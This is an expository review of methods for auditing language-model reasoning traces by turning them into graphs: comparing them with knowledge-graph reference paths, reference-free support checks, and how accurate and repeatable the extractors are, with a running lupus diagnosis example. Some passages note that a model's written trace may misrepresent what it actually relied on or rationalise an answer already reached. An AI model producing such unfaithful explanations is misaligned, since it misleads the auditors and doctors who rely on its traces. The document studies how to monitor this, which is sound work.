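Comparing a model's path with a reference can show that the reasoning stops before it reaches the answer. Asked for the currency of the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado, ChatGPT wrote two steps, both restating that Brazil had used the cruzado. It then correctly answered "Brazilian real", though the real did not appear in either step. The software matched both steps to the same fact and rejected the path.

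In another example, the method rejected a true statement. Asked where the author of *The Story of My Life* died, ChatGPT wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The graph gives her place of death as Easton, which is in Connecticut, but the match scored 0.57, so the software recorded a factual error. ChatGPT's statement that Rihanna was raised in Barbados was also true but less specific than the reference, since the dataset has Saint Michael, a parish of Barbados. The software matched that step to the fact that Rihanna's nationality is Barbadian, and the reasoning passed.

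Nguyen and colleagues calculated the edit distance, the smallest number of steps one must add or remove to turn the model's path into the true one. If the dataset allowed several true paths, they used the closest. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, edit distance distinguishes a path with one missing step from a path that is wrong throughout.

On both Complex WebQuestions and GrailQA, answer accuracy exceeded path validity by about 16 percentage points, averaged across models. On Complex WebQuestions, ChatGPT scored 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for paths, while Vicuna, an open model with 33 billion parameters, scored 44.5 and 15.9. Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap grows with model size, but this pattern is less consistent than the averages suggest. It roughly holds on GrailQA, but on Complex WebQuestions the gap was slightly narrower for ChatGPT than for two Qwen models that they list as far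 smaller than ChatGPT.

Matching errors also inflate the gap. A valid path must end on the correct answer, so each valid path that the software wrongly rejects counts as a right answer with wrong reasoning. Two doctoral students checked 100 of ChatGPT's answers by hand. They judged 95% of the paths that the software accepted to be valid, but found that the software had recognized only 84% of the valid ones. A rough correction for both kinds of error would shrink ChatGPT's gap on Complex WebQuestions from about 12 points to about 7, counting all its responses.

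The students were told to mark a path as incorrect if any of its entities or relations was absent from the dataset's true paths. They could therefore catch bad matches, but they would also reject a sound argument that followed a different path, as the software did.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models can recognize a valid path, which matters for systems such as VeriLLMed that let a language model choose among routes. They mixed valid paths with three kinds of invalid ones: paths with wrong entities, paths with shuffled steps and paths from other questions. Without examples in the prompt, most models scored between 75% and 93%, but a model that rejected every path would have scored 75% because invalid paths carried three-quarters of the weight in the score. LLaMA2-70B scored 78% while accepting only 19% of the valid paths. ChatGPT did much better but still rejected 30% of them.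 Current models are far stronger, so these figures are mainly a reason to report how often a model rejects valid paths along with its overall accuracy.

### Objections to reference paths

If a reference contains only one good argument, comparing a model's path with it can make other good arguments look wrong. A doctor could diagnose lupus from the rash, from a blood test or by excluding other diseases, and a model that took any of these routes could be right. Nguyen and colleagues compare the model's path with the closest true path, which helps only if the dataset lists the route the model took. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can overlook missing errors when their references leave out alternative routes, and they suggest adding more routes.

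Gaps in the graph are a related problem. Nguyen and colleagues say they assume the graph is complete. But the full graph, Freebase, has about 126 million facts, and they used only the parts that the datasets' own queries return, to keep the search manageable. A model could therefore cite a true fact from elsewhere in Freebase and still be marked as making a factual error. In medicine, new findings make any graph outdated, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect both relation and branch errors. They recommend updating the sources and having experts verify sensitive cases. Until someone does so, a relation error is best read as "not found in this graph", which gives a doctor reason to check the step but doesn't show that it is wrong.

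The most far-reaching objection is that the software builds the reference from the known answer. It looks for routes to lupus because lupus is correct. Given Lyme disease as the answer, it would have found the route from joint pain to Lyme disease just as easily. A reference path therefore shows that a finding is connected with a disease, but not whether the finding favors that disease over its rivals, which is the difficulty in the lupus case.

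Nobody knows a real patient's correct diagnosis in advance. Missing and branch errors both depend on that diagnosis, so an auditor monitoring a model in a hospital could check only for relation errors unless they had another standard. This limit doesn't affect VeriLLMed's use by developers who are testing a model on exam questions, which is the use Xiang and colleagues present. They name clinical notes and longer patient records as future work.

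### Comparing whole graphs

A single path cannot show how several intermediate answers combine. Liu and colleagues compare whole graphs with references from a dataset. They examine the graph as an output, not as a record of hidden reasoning. Their main source is the development set of MuSiQue, which has 2,417 questions that each require two to four facts. MuSiQue splits each question into smaller ones, records which depend on which, and identifies the paragraph that answers each.

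Nine models were tested with progressively less help. In the easiest setting, the model received the smaller questions with their answers and only had to draw the arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew every arrow correctly for 98.6% of questions. In the hardest setting, the model received only the original question and some paragraphs, and had to produce the whole graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then recovered 96% of the reference steps and 89% of the arrows, while Llama-3.1-70B recovered 80% and 61%. The share of arrows that Llama recovered fell from 78% for questions that required two facts to 34% for those that required four.

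Models that scored well on the graph's arrows did not always answer the smaller questions well. When GPT-5 received the smaller questions without their answers, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for the arrows but only 0.47 for the answers. Llama-3.1-70B scored lower on the arrows, at 0.91, but higher on the answers, at 0.63. An auditor who checked only the shape of the graph would wrongly rank GPT-5 above Llama-3.1-70B for factual content.

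Liu and colleagues also measured how much wrong arrows worsen confidence estimates calculated from the graph. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each smaller question ten times for every combination of answers to the questions it depended on, and used the frequency of each answer as its probability. The software multiplied the probabilities along the graph for each possible set of intermediate answers, then added up the products for each final answer.

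With the reference graph, this method helped find mistakes. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong step in 70% of cases. The researchers then took 446 questions for which Llama's own arrows formed a graph that was free of loops and connected to the final question but did not match the reference. Replacing the reference arrows with Llama's lowered the score for final answers from 0.657 to 0.599, so passing these formal checks does not make a graph reliable.

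These comparisons also depend on a reference, and Liu and colleagues admit that some questions have more than one valid graph. The software partly allows for this by matching steps by meaning instead of exact wording. In the hardest setting, it also counts an arrow as recovered even if the model inserted extra steps between the two that the arrow connects. But it cannot credit a model that divided the question into entirely different steps.

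### Checks that need no reference

Without a reference, an auditor can still check whether the trace supports its own conclusions. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* with a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several steps. They split the trace into segments and treat the description of the case as the starting point. For each segment, a language model labels how earlier segments, singly or in pairs, relate to it. *Entailment* means that the earlier text establishes the segment, *implied* means that it gives weaker support, and the other labels are *neutral* and *contradiction*.

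A program then works backward from each segment to find a set of premises that supports it. One set is enough, but every premise in that set must itself have support, all the way back to the case description. This is called an AND-OR search. A segment is *supported* if the search succeeds. It is an *orphan* if no earlier text supports it, and *unsupported* if it has candidate premises but no set of them can be fully traced back to the case description.

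In the lupus trace, one failed step can make later steps fail. Step 1 repeats the case description and is supported. Step 4, that Lyme disease also causes rash and joint pain, is a textbook fact, but it doesn't follow from the case or the earlier steps, so it would probably be an orphan. If the language model classifies step 5 as following only from the case and step 4 together, step 5 is unsupported because one of its premises is an orphan. If step 6 then has only steps 3 and 5 as premises, the final answer is unsupported too, even though every step is medically reasonable.

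Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 40 real cases in pediatric urology. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next clinical step in each case and explained why. Two doctors labeled 160 of the resulting 305 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The uncertain label covered vague and partly true statements. The method had to accept the correct segments and flag the rest.

Language models that judged the segments directly accepted far too many problematic ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 95% of the correct segments but flagged only 21% of the problematic ones. When the same model only labeled relations and the program did the rest, the method accepted 53% of the correct segments and flagged 64% of the problematic ones. Kohli and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. This score rose from 0.340 to 0.577, slightly above the 0.568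 of the best direct judge, GPT-5.4 mini.

That improvement is smaller than it looks, since a coin flip would score 0.5. The simple average of GPT-OSS-120B's two rates barely changes, from 57.9% to 58.3%. For this model, the hypergraph mostly made the audit stricter without making it much better at telling good segments from bad. By the same average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 65% as a direct judge, higher than any version of the hypergraph. An auditor who mainly fears approving bad advice may still prefer the stricter method, but it would likely also flag nearly half of the good segments.

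In one case, a boy had a history of testicular pain, a varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The model recommended no further imaging, which the doctors marked as wrong because the boy needed a yearly ultrasound. The program labeled this recommendation unsupported because every set of premises for it included a segment that lacked support. The doctors accepted the model's statement that an emergency was unlikely without fever or sudden severe pain, but the program labeled it an orphan.

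A rule about distance may explain some of these false alarms. The program discards *implied* links if the nearest premise is three or more segments back, because weak links at that distance often reflect a shared topic rather than real support. But a doctor returns to the patient's history throughout a diagnosis. In the lupus trace, step 5 is five segments from the case description, so the program would discard an implied link from the case alone. Orphans made up 38% to 46% of segments in the urology cases, compared with 26% to 32% in a set of mathematical proofs. Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to medical claims that models leave unanchored. The distance rule probably contributes too, because medical support is more often implied.

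The method checks semantic support and deliberately does not check whether claims are true. If a trace starts from a false claim and reasons consistently from it, the later steps can all be supported. The method also uses only the text, so it does not show what the model relied on.

An auditor without a reference path can rely on reviewers' knowledge to check facts. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting each trace into a five-level graph, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check calculations, and language models or people vote on the segments that require judgment. Each reviewer sees only a few segments, so that nobody can reconstruct a company's full trace. This might persuade companies that now withhold traces to allow outside audits. But a reviewer who receives step 6 of the lupus trace without steps 3 and 5 cannot judge whether the answer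 follows from them.

Huang and colleagues include faithfulness among the properties to audit, but people who vote on a segment have no evidence about what influenced the model. Voting is better suited to checking factual validity, where its benefit depends on reviewers making independent mistakes. In one calculation, the researchers assume that human reviewers are wrong 30% of the time. If five such reviewers err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if all five wrongly believe that a patient who remembers no tick bite cannot have Lyme disease, they will all approve the error.

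## How accurate and repeatable the extracted graph is

When an extracted path differs from a reference, the error may be in the model's reasoning or in the extraction. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how often the extractor makes mistakes and how much its graph changes when it is run again on the same text.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Suppose a careful reader draws five arrows in the lupus trace: from step 1 to steps 2 and 4, from step 4 to step 5, and from steps 3 and 5 to step 6. A program draws four arrows. Three match the reader's, and the fourth runs from step 2 to step 4, a connection that isn't in the text.

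| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the program's arrows that are right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of the right arrows that the program found | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | Arrows in both graphs, divided by arrows in either | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.54 |

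Precision and recall treat the reader's graph as the standard. The other three measures stay the same if the two graphs are swapped, so they can also compare graphs from two people or two programs. Jaccard overlap is lower than F1 whenever two graphs partly match, so comparing a Jaccard score with an F1 score can mislead.

Alpha measures agreement after correcting for chance. Six steps allow 15 possible arrows from an earlier step to a later one. The reader and the program agree on 12 of them, both drawing three and both omitting nine. That is 80% agreement, but most pairs of steps have no arrow, so two people placing arrows at random would often agree too. Given how many arrows the two graphs contain, chance would produce disagreement on 43.4% of the pairs. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, or 1 − 0.200/0.434 ≈ 0.54. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0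 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

*Test-retest similarity* compares two graphs that the same extractor makes from the same trace. If the program's second run kept three of the four arrows from its first run and added none, the Jaccard overlap would be 3/4. A high score does not imply accuracy, since a program that drew the same graph every time would score 1 even if that graph included the false arrow from step 2 to step 4.

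### How well programs match people

People can agree closely about these graphs. Lee and colleagues had two people label each of their 31 traces, and alpha was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for links. Links counted as matching only if they connected the same two nodes and had the same type. The annotators were four of the researchers, and they all worked from one colleague's division of the text into steps. People new to the scheme might agree less, and nobody tested whether two people would divide a trace in the same places.

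Automatic labelling was nearly as good as human labelling on nodes but much worse on links. Measured against the human labels, the best model for each task reached an F1 of 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for links. These scores can't be compared directly with the human alphas, but alpha between model and people was 0.820 for nodes and 0.677 for links. Some of the disagreement on links is about their type, because mistaking an inference for a fact tends to change the type of the link that leads to it. Other models did worse on links, with an F1 of only 0.425 for GPT-5 mini and 0.583 for Gemini 3 Flash. The Gemini 3 Pro service kept failing on 289 of the 1,260 automatically processed traces, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash for those. As a result, the links in nearly a quarter of the published graphs are probably less accurate than the best model's F1 would lead readers to expect.

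The automatic graphs score higher when they are compared with manually corrected versions of themselves. One person edited the graphs of 30 traces, and the originals scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for links against the edited versions. But an editor tends to leave a plausible link in place, even if nobody drawing the graph from scratch would have included it. Lee and colleagues say that a comparison with graphs drawn from scratch would likely give lower scores. An auditor can treat 0.869 as a rough measure of how well a reviewer would accept the graph's links and 0.646 as a rough measure of how closely they match the links a person would have drawn, though the two scores come from different traces.

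Small error rates for links can add up to large ones for paths. If an extractor found each link 90% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would recover a complete ten-link path only 35% of the time. A step often has several paths to the answer, so a missed link matters less. But missed links still affect some findings. For example, Lee and colleagues report that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces have no path to the final answer, but some of those steps may have a path in the text that the extractor missed.

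Banfi and colleagues tested a much smaller extractor, Llama 3.1 8B, on 95 pairs of steps. Its labels matched the annotators' combined verdict for 85.3% of the pairs. It agreed with one of the researchers 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than an outside reviewer did (84.2%). This is impressive for a small model, but only about a fifth of the sampled pairs had no link, whereas the great majority of pairs in a full trace have none. A trace of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, of which perhaps 150 have a real link. If the model drew a false link for just 5% of the rest, the graph would contain 240 false links, more than the number of real ones. The sample also came from shorter traces, because longer ones were impractical to annotate.

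Berdoz and colleagues manually checked 200 inferences in their puzzle graphs and found 151 fully correct. Most of the others were missing a premise but had no invented ones. With this kind of error, the lupus graph might lack the arrow from step 5 to step 6, and an auditor would then judge the diagnosis as if the model had based it on the rash alone.

### The same medical trace extracted twice

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, by Nisarg Patel, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, provides the most informative test of repeatability in medicine. Patel gave 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received each case with three different prompts. One asked directly for possible diagnoses and their probabilities, one told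 the model to argue against its leading diagnosis, and one asked it to defend or revise each diagnosis in a structured reflection. GPT-5.4 then turned the resulting 750 traces into graphs. The traces are explanations the models wrote on request, so they may differ from any reasoning the developers keep hidden.

Patel compared 30 of the graphs with their traces. Of 1,783 links, 1,754 were correct, a precision of 98.4%. Recall averaged 94.8% but was only 78% in one graph. These figures are high, but they depend on the judgment of one physician, who also designed the study. A second reviewer would have let Patel measure how much doctors agree on what counts as a link.

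Patel combined five measures into a score from 0 to 1 for comparing whole graphs. Three cover overlap in clinical features, diagnoses and qualifiers such as "acute-onset", and the other two cover aspects of the graph's form. A second score uses only the three clinical measures.

| Graphs compared | Comparisons | Combined score | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trace, GPT-5.4 twice | 10 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
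| Same trace, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Node labels shuffled at random | 50 | 0.466 | About 0.001 |

Graphs from two different extractors have a combined agreement score of 0.593, compared with 0.466 for graphs with shuffled labels. If 0.466 is the floor and the test-retest score of 0.825 is the ceiling, the extractors' score is only about 35% of the way from floor to ceiling: (0.593 − 0.466) / (0.825 − 0.466) = 0.354. On content alone, it is about 29% of the way.

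These percentages are rough because the floor, the ceiling and the score between them come from different, small samples. Judging by the spread Patel reports, sampling error alone could put the 35% anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The ceiling is particularly uncertain. GPT-5.4 had received the correct diagnosis along with each trace, so Patel repeated 20 extractions without it to check whether it had biased the graphs. The graphs extracted with and without the diagnosis had a similarity of 0.862, higher than when GPT-5.4 did exactly the same task twice. Withholding information is unlikely to make an extractor more consistent, so the difference is probably noise.

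### Correct links in different graphs

Near-perfect precision and low agreement between extractors can occur together. Suppose that two extractors each draw four links from the lupus trace:

| First extractor | Second extractor |
|---|---|
| Rash after sun exposure, supports, lupus | Photosensitive rash, supports, lupus |
| Rash, supports, Lyme disease | Rash, supports, Lyme disease |
| Joint pain, supports, Lyme disease | Joint pain, supports, Lyme disease |
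| No tick exposure, argues against, Lyme disease | Absence of exposure to ticks, argues against, Lyme disease |

A doctor would mark all eight links correct. If the software counts only exact label matches, however, the graphs share two of six distinct links, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Wording probably explains much of the disagreement in Patel's study, since the content score depends on matching labels. Claude Opus 4.7 may also have left out relationships that GPT-5.4 included. Patel checked only GPT-5.4's graphs by hand, so the published results are not enough to determine this.

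The cause matters little if an auditor's software compares labels directly. If the reference path starts from "photosensitive rash", the software would mark the second extractor's path correct and the first extractor's path incorrect, although both came from the same trace. Matching by meaning helps, but it can also merge findings that a doctor would keep separate. It is safer to check the trace whenever the extracted path and the reference differ, and to attribute an error or omission to the model only if the trace itself contains it.

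If graphs from two models have a similarity of 0.6, they differ no more than the graphs two extractors produced from a single trace. An auditor should use the same extractor for both models and run it more than once on each trace to see how much of the difference remains.

### Why graphs of similar cases looked no more alike

Patel built the similarity score to answer another question, whether models reuse reasoning patterns across similar cases. Experienced doctors seem to do something similar with mental patterns called diagnostic schemas. If models do too, their graphs should look more alike for similar cases than for dissimilar ones. Patel sorted the 50 cases into 20 groups, first by organ system and then by the similarity of their text.

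Graphs from the same group were about as similar on average (0.475) as graphs from different groups (0.472). None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Graphs from two models were also about as similar when both models got a case right (0.488) as when both got it wrong (0.484).

Patel's breakdown shows that the combined score could hardly have revealed a difference in clinical content. Overlap in features and diagnoses carries 45% of the weight but supplies only about 0.3% of the average score. About 89% comes from two measures of form. One compares which types of node and link occur together, and the other compares the share of links that distinguish between diagnoses. Almost any two graphs score high on these, at about 0.88 and 0.98 respectively, because every graph follows the same scheme. Nearly all the rest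 comes from the qualifiers, because 587 of the 750 graphs contain none and the software treats two empty lists as a perfect match.

Patel therefore repeated the comparison with the content score alone. Similarity was 0.0021 within groups and 0.0006 between them. It was higher within groups for all 15 combinations, as expected, and significantly so for seven, but 0.0021 is only about 0.5% of the content score's test-retest similarity of 0.43.

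The 0.43 is low for two extractions of the same text, but the formula accounts for part of the shortfall. The content score averages three overlaps and, unlike the combined score, counts the overlap between two empty lists of qualifiers as zero, so two identical graphs without qualifiers would score 0.67 instead of 1. Even allowing for this, the extractor often chose different findings on its second run, or worded them differently. Patel acknowledges that such an unreliable measure would hide part of any real consistency.

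Overlap would also tend to be low because the extractor keeps the wording of the trace, so two patients' kidney test results would count as different features if the numbers differed. Patel also tried matching features by meaning, but this raised overlap within groups only from 0.002 to 0.003. The groups are also broad, so two neurological cases may involve unrelated diseases. Without graphs of doctors' reasoning about the same cases, nobody knows what score a consistent expert would get. Patel frames the result as showing that this method cannot detect schemas in these traces. It is good evidence of that, but weak evidence that the models lack schemas.

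### Where extractors disagree

Extractors agree much more about links when the nodes are already given. Liu, Zhang and Lei gave three extractors the same solutions to mathematics problems, already divided into numbered steps, and asked which earlier steps each step depended on. F1 between pairs of extractors ranged from 0.919 to 0.945, and Jaccard overlap from 0.871 to 0.911. The audited model had written each solution in a fixed format, usually with three to ten steps and a separate line for each step's result. Dependencies are easier to find in text this orderly than in a rambling medical trace. Agreement between models also does not guarantee agreement with people, because the models may make the same mistakes.

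*HPFA* (2026) tests each stage of extraction separately, which locates disagreement more precisely. The system combines successful and failed attempts at the same problem in one hypergraph to find where the failed ones went wrong. On 200 problems, the paper compares the extractor, Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. F1 was 84.9% to 92.2% for dividing the text into steps and 84.3% to 89.6% for finding links. It was lowest, at 76.3% to 83.1%, for deciding which differently worded steps mean the same thing.

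Each model received the same input at each stage, so these figures do not include the effect of earlier disagreements on later stages. Multiplying the three scores for each pair of models gives 59% to 66%, a crude estimate of how much whole graphs might agree. The researchers note that agreement measures stability "rather than correctness". To check correctness, they had two people review 50 finished graphs, and both judged 44 of them reasonable. This is a loose test, because a reviewer may call a whole graph reasonable despite a few bad links.

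In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026), the audited model follows each step with a list of the earlier steps it depends on, so the links don't have to be found afterward. A second model then splits the steps into single facts but isn't allowed to change the dependencies. Splitting can still create false links. Step 1 of the lupus trace would become two facts, fever and joint pain, and both would keep the step's link to step 2. The graph could then show "fever often means infection" as depending partly on joint pain. The links are also only the model's own account of its reasoning.

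### Stability of scores calculated from a graph

A score calculated from a graph can be more repeatable than the graph itself if the extraction errors average out. Berdoz and colleagues tested this for what they call reasoning efficiency, which is higher when a model's reasoning concentrates on a few claims instead of spreading over many. They first took one trace from each of three models and extracted its graph three times. The Jaccard overlap between the sets of claims was 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.89 for Kimi K2 and 0.98 for Qwen3. The traces were short, with about 23 to 38 distinct claims, and the overlap does not measure whether the arrows between claims matched.

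The researchers then repeated the test with six extractors. The published overlaps compare runs of the same extractor, so they do not show whether different extractors found the same claims. Berdoz and colleagues report that efficiency varies by only 1.9% across extractors, but their detailed results suggest more variation. Averaged over the three models' traces, efficiency ranges from about 0.15 with GPT-5.2 to 0.22 with GPT-OSS, a variation of roughly 12%. They also report no sign that extractors favor their own family of models, yet the highest value, 0.29, is for Qwen3's extraction of its own trace. With so few traces, this could be chance. All six extractors gave DeepSeek's trace the lowest efficiency, although for two of them the margin was only 0.01. Rankings may therefore be more consistent across extractors than the values themselves.

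In another test, the researchers deliberately added random arrows to the graphs. One arrow changed efficiency by about 17% for the smallest puzzles and 4% for the largest, and four changed it by 34% and 8%. Larger graphs are more robust, but the test was mild. About a quarter of the inferences the researchers checked by hand had some fault, so a graph with more than a hundred claims probably contains far more than four errors. Those errors may also follow a pattern, such as always omitting the second premise, in which case they would not average out as random ones do.

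### Agreement about the text and evidence about the model

Even perfect agreement between extractors would show only that the graph matches the text. Extractors and doctors would draw the same arrows from the lupus trace whether the model relied on the rash or on the referring doctor's note. Patel makes the same distinction, describing the graphs as "expressed reasoning, not internal model cognition".

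Testing the model still requires a reliable graph, because the test checks a prediction taken from the graph. If the graph shows that step 6 depends on step 5, removing step 5 should make the model less likely to answer "lupus". If the answer stays the same, the trace may have misrepresented what the model relied on. But if one extractor draws an arrow from step 5 to step 6 and another does not, the same result counts against the first graph and fits the second.

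## What the graph leaves out and what it adds

Even if every extractor produced the same graph from a trace, that graph would omit most of the text and might include links that aren't in the text. Omissions matter only if the audit needs the missing material. Added links are more dangerous because they tend to make the reasoning look better than it was.

### The limit on what a graph can carry

Let M be something an auditor wants to know about the model, such as whether it would have answered "lupus" without the doctor's note. Let T be the trace, and let G be a graph that a program computes from the trace alone. *Mutual information*, written I and measured in bits, is how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The *data processing inequality* then states:

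I(M; G) ≤ I(M; T)

The graph cannot carry more information about the model than the trace does. They carry the same amount only if the trace contains no information about the model beyond what the graph contains. This limit holds for every extractor, however capable, including one that makes random choices.

Suppose that in half of all cases a model would change its answer if rerun. It writes "probably" in 80% of the traces for those cases and 20% of the traces for the others, and nothing else in the text indicates whether the answer is stable. Whether "probably" appears then gives the auditor about 0.28 bits of information about the answer's stability. A graph made from the trace keeps all of this information if it records the word and none if it drops it, and no arrangement of arrows can raise the amount above 0.28 bits.

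The inequality does not apply to evidence from outside the trace. An elicited path is new text from the model, and rerunning the model without the doctor's note produces new behavior, so both can reveal things the trace does not. An extractor may also add its own medical knowledge, but that is information about lupus, not about the audited model. An answer key helps establish whether the model was right, but an auditor who has the key can check that without a graph.

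The limit also concerns what information the graph contains, not how easy it is to read, so an auditor may well notice something in a graph that they would have missed in a long text.

### Which losses matter

Comparing traces requires discarding some detail. If one trace cites a "photosensitive rash" and another cites a "rash after sun exposure" in the same argument, software can only treat them alike by ignoring the wording. A graph format is sufficient for an audit question if any two traces with the same graph also have the same answer to that question. An auditor can test a format by looking for two traces that share a graph but differ in the answer. Each row of this table changes the lupus trace in a way that some format would not record.

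| What is lost | Change to the lupus trace | Format that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt and confidence | Step 3 becomes "might point to lupus" | Links without a strength |
| Ruled-out options | Step 5 is missing | A single path from rash to lupus |
| Order | Step 6 comes first and the reasons follow | Links between medical entities |
| Joint premises | Steps 3 and 5 become separate, sufficient reasons | An ordinary arrow from each step |
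| Content inside a step | "Lupus" and "Lyme disease" change places throughout | Arrows without text |
| Abandoned branches | The model first argues for Lyme disease, then gives up | Only the steps that lead to the answer |
| Entities outside the vocabulary | The model mentions a drug that can cause lupus | Diseases and symptoms only |

The change in order could matter a great deal. If "lupus" appears in the trace before the reasons for it, those reasons may be justifying an answer the model had already reached. An auditor who suspects this needs to know where in the trace the answer first appeared. Order doesn't matter if the auditor is only checking whether the stated reasons are medically sound.

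Some formats avoid several of these losses. The graphs in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* include links for evidence against a diagnosis, and they record the model's confidence in each diagnosis before and after the model reconsiders. In one example, the model starts with 60% confidence in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It then lists evidence against this diagnosis and ends with 65% confidence in sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A single path to sarcoidosis would not show that the model first favored a different diagnosis.

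But even this format has only one type of link for evidence against a diagnosis, so it can't distinguish "argues against" from "rules out". Suppose the lupus trace had included the false claim that the lack of a known tick bite rules out Lyme disease. The extractor would probably record "no known tick bite, argues against, Lyme disease". That link is reasonable, so a doctor checking the graph would approve it and miss the error.

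A graph can include only the facts that its vocabulary can express. Xiang and colleagues work mainly with diseases and symptoms, which are two of the 11 types of entity in their knowledge graph and less than 1% of its entities. Many of the other types, such as genes and molecules, would rarely matter in a diagnosis, but drugs often do. If a patient with a rash takes hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug that can cause a form of lupus, a graph limited to diseases and symptoms cannot include the cause. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing exam questions that fit the vocabulary, but an auditor of real cases cannot choose patients that way. One of their interviewees said that surgical cases would also need anatomical structures and procedures.

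### What remains when the text is gone

Banfi and colleagues tested an extreme case of loss by removing all the words. They trained a graph neural network, a program that learns by passing information along the links of a graph, to predict whether a trace ended in the right answer. The network received each step's position in the trace, the number of arrows into and out of it, and the type and strength of each link. The traces came from three small open models answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For comparison, they used a simple statistical model to make the same prediction from the length of the trace.

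| Model that wrote the traces | Accuracy from length | Accuracy from structure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 64.8% |

The structure of a trace thus contains some information about whether the answer is right, beyond what its length reveals. The accuracies overstate this signal because right and wrong answers were not equally common, and a program can gain accuracy by favoring the more common one. The researchers also report macro F1, which weights both outcomes equally and would be about 50 for random guesses. Predictions based on structure scored 62.0 and 58.2 for the two DeepSeek models and only 51.5 for MiMo.

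The researchers estimated how much each step contributed to the program's predictions. When it correctly predicted that an answer was right, the most important steps were in the first fifth to quarter of the trace, where the model set out the problem and planned its approach. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, the important steps were nearer the middle and tended to combine many earlier ones. This might help an auditor decide which traces to read first, but a step with many incoming arrows is not necessarily a mistake.

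A second network classified individual steps, with GPT-5 mini's labels taken as correct. It recognized 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, where a coin flip would get 50%. But it recognized only 7.9% of hallucinated steps, meaning steps with a false or unsupported claim, and 7.0% of partly hallucinated ones. Banfi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that redundancy depends on a step's relation to other steps, which arrows can show, while a false claim is usually a fault within one step.

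The lupus trace shows why this must be true of some errors. If we swapped "lupus" and "Lyme disease" throughout, every arrow would stay in place, but step 3 would become the claim that a rash after sun exposure points to Lyme disease. A program that receives only the arrows must make the same prediction for both versions.

Structure may still contain information about false claims, despite the 7.9%. Random guesses among the three labels would have found about a third of the hallucinated steps, so the network must have given nearly all of them another label. Networks often do this when one label dominates the training data, which can hide a weak signal.

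When the researchers restored some of the text by adding an embedding of each step, the network predicted right answers less accurately. For the smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 64.8%. The text must contain at least as much information as a graph computed from it, so the most likely explanation is that the network, which trained on fewer than 400 traces, had too few examples to learn from the embeddings.

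Discarding text can therefore be an advantage. In another test, the researchers generated five answers to each question in a general knowledge benchmark and used several methods to pick one. The structural method picked a correct answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a reward model that read the text and 43.2% for an average answer. The structural method was trained on other traces from the same model, which may explain part of its lead.

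### Doubts and abandoned steps

Reasoning models often comment on their own work, such as by writing "this seems off." A graph of claims usually drops these comments, but Lee and colleagues kept them as *Reflection* nodes and compared them with the quality of the steps they refer to. Across three reasoning models, on mathematics and science questions, a language model judged 78.1% of steps correct when the comment was positive, 66.2% when it was uncertain, and 45.6% when it was negative. The judge saw only earlier steps, so the comment could not have affected its verdict.

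The size of the effect depends on the extractor. When GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces instead of the Gemini models, the order stayed the same, but the difference between positive and negative comments fell from 29 percentage points to 15. Doubt alone is also a poor error detector, since almost half of the steps with negative comments were correct. It is more useful for deciding what to check first. If the model had followed step 3 with "but I'm not sure about this", a doctor with little time should start there. An entity path would not show that doubt.

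Pruning a graph to the steps behind the answer removes far more. In Banfi and colleagues' traces, merging repetitions and removing steps that GPT-5 mini labeled unnecessary eliminated about 56% of steps on average, and about 92% in the longest third of traces.

Much of what pruning removes is wrong. Lee and colleagues sorted the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces by where their links led:

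| Where the error leads | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| No path to the final answer | 79.6% |
| A correct answer | 6.0% |
| A wrong answer | 14.4% |

These figures are averages over three models and two sets of questions. Of all 8,134 errors, 82.8% had no path to the answer and 11.2% led to a wrong one. Models not trained to write long reasoning mostly showed a different pattern. On the science questions, only 39.0% of the errors by Qwen2.5-32B had no path to the answer, compared with 86.4% for DeepSeek-R1.

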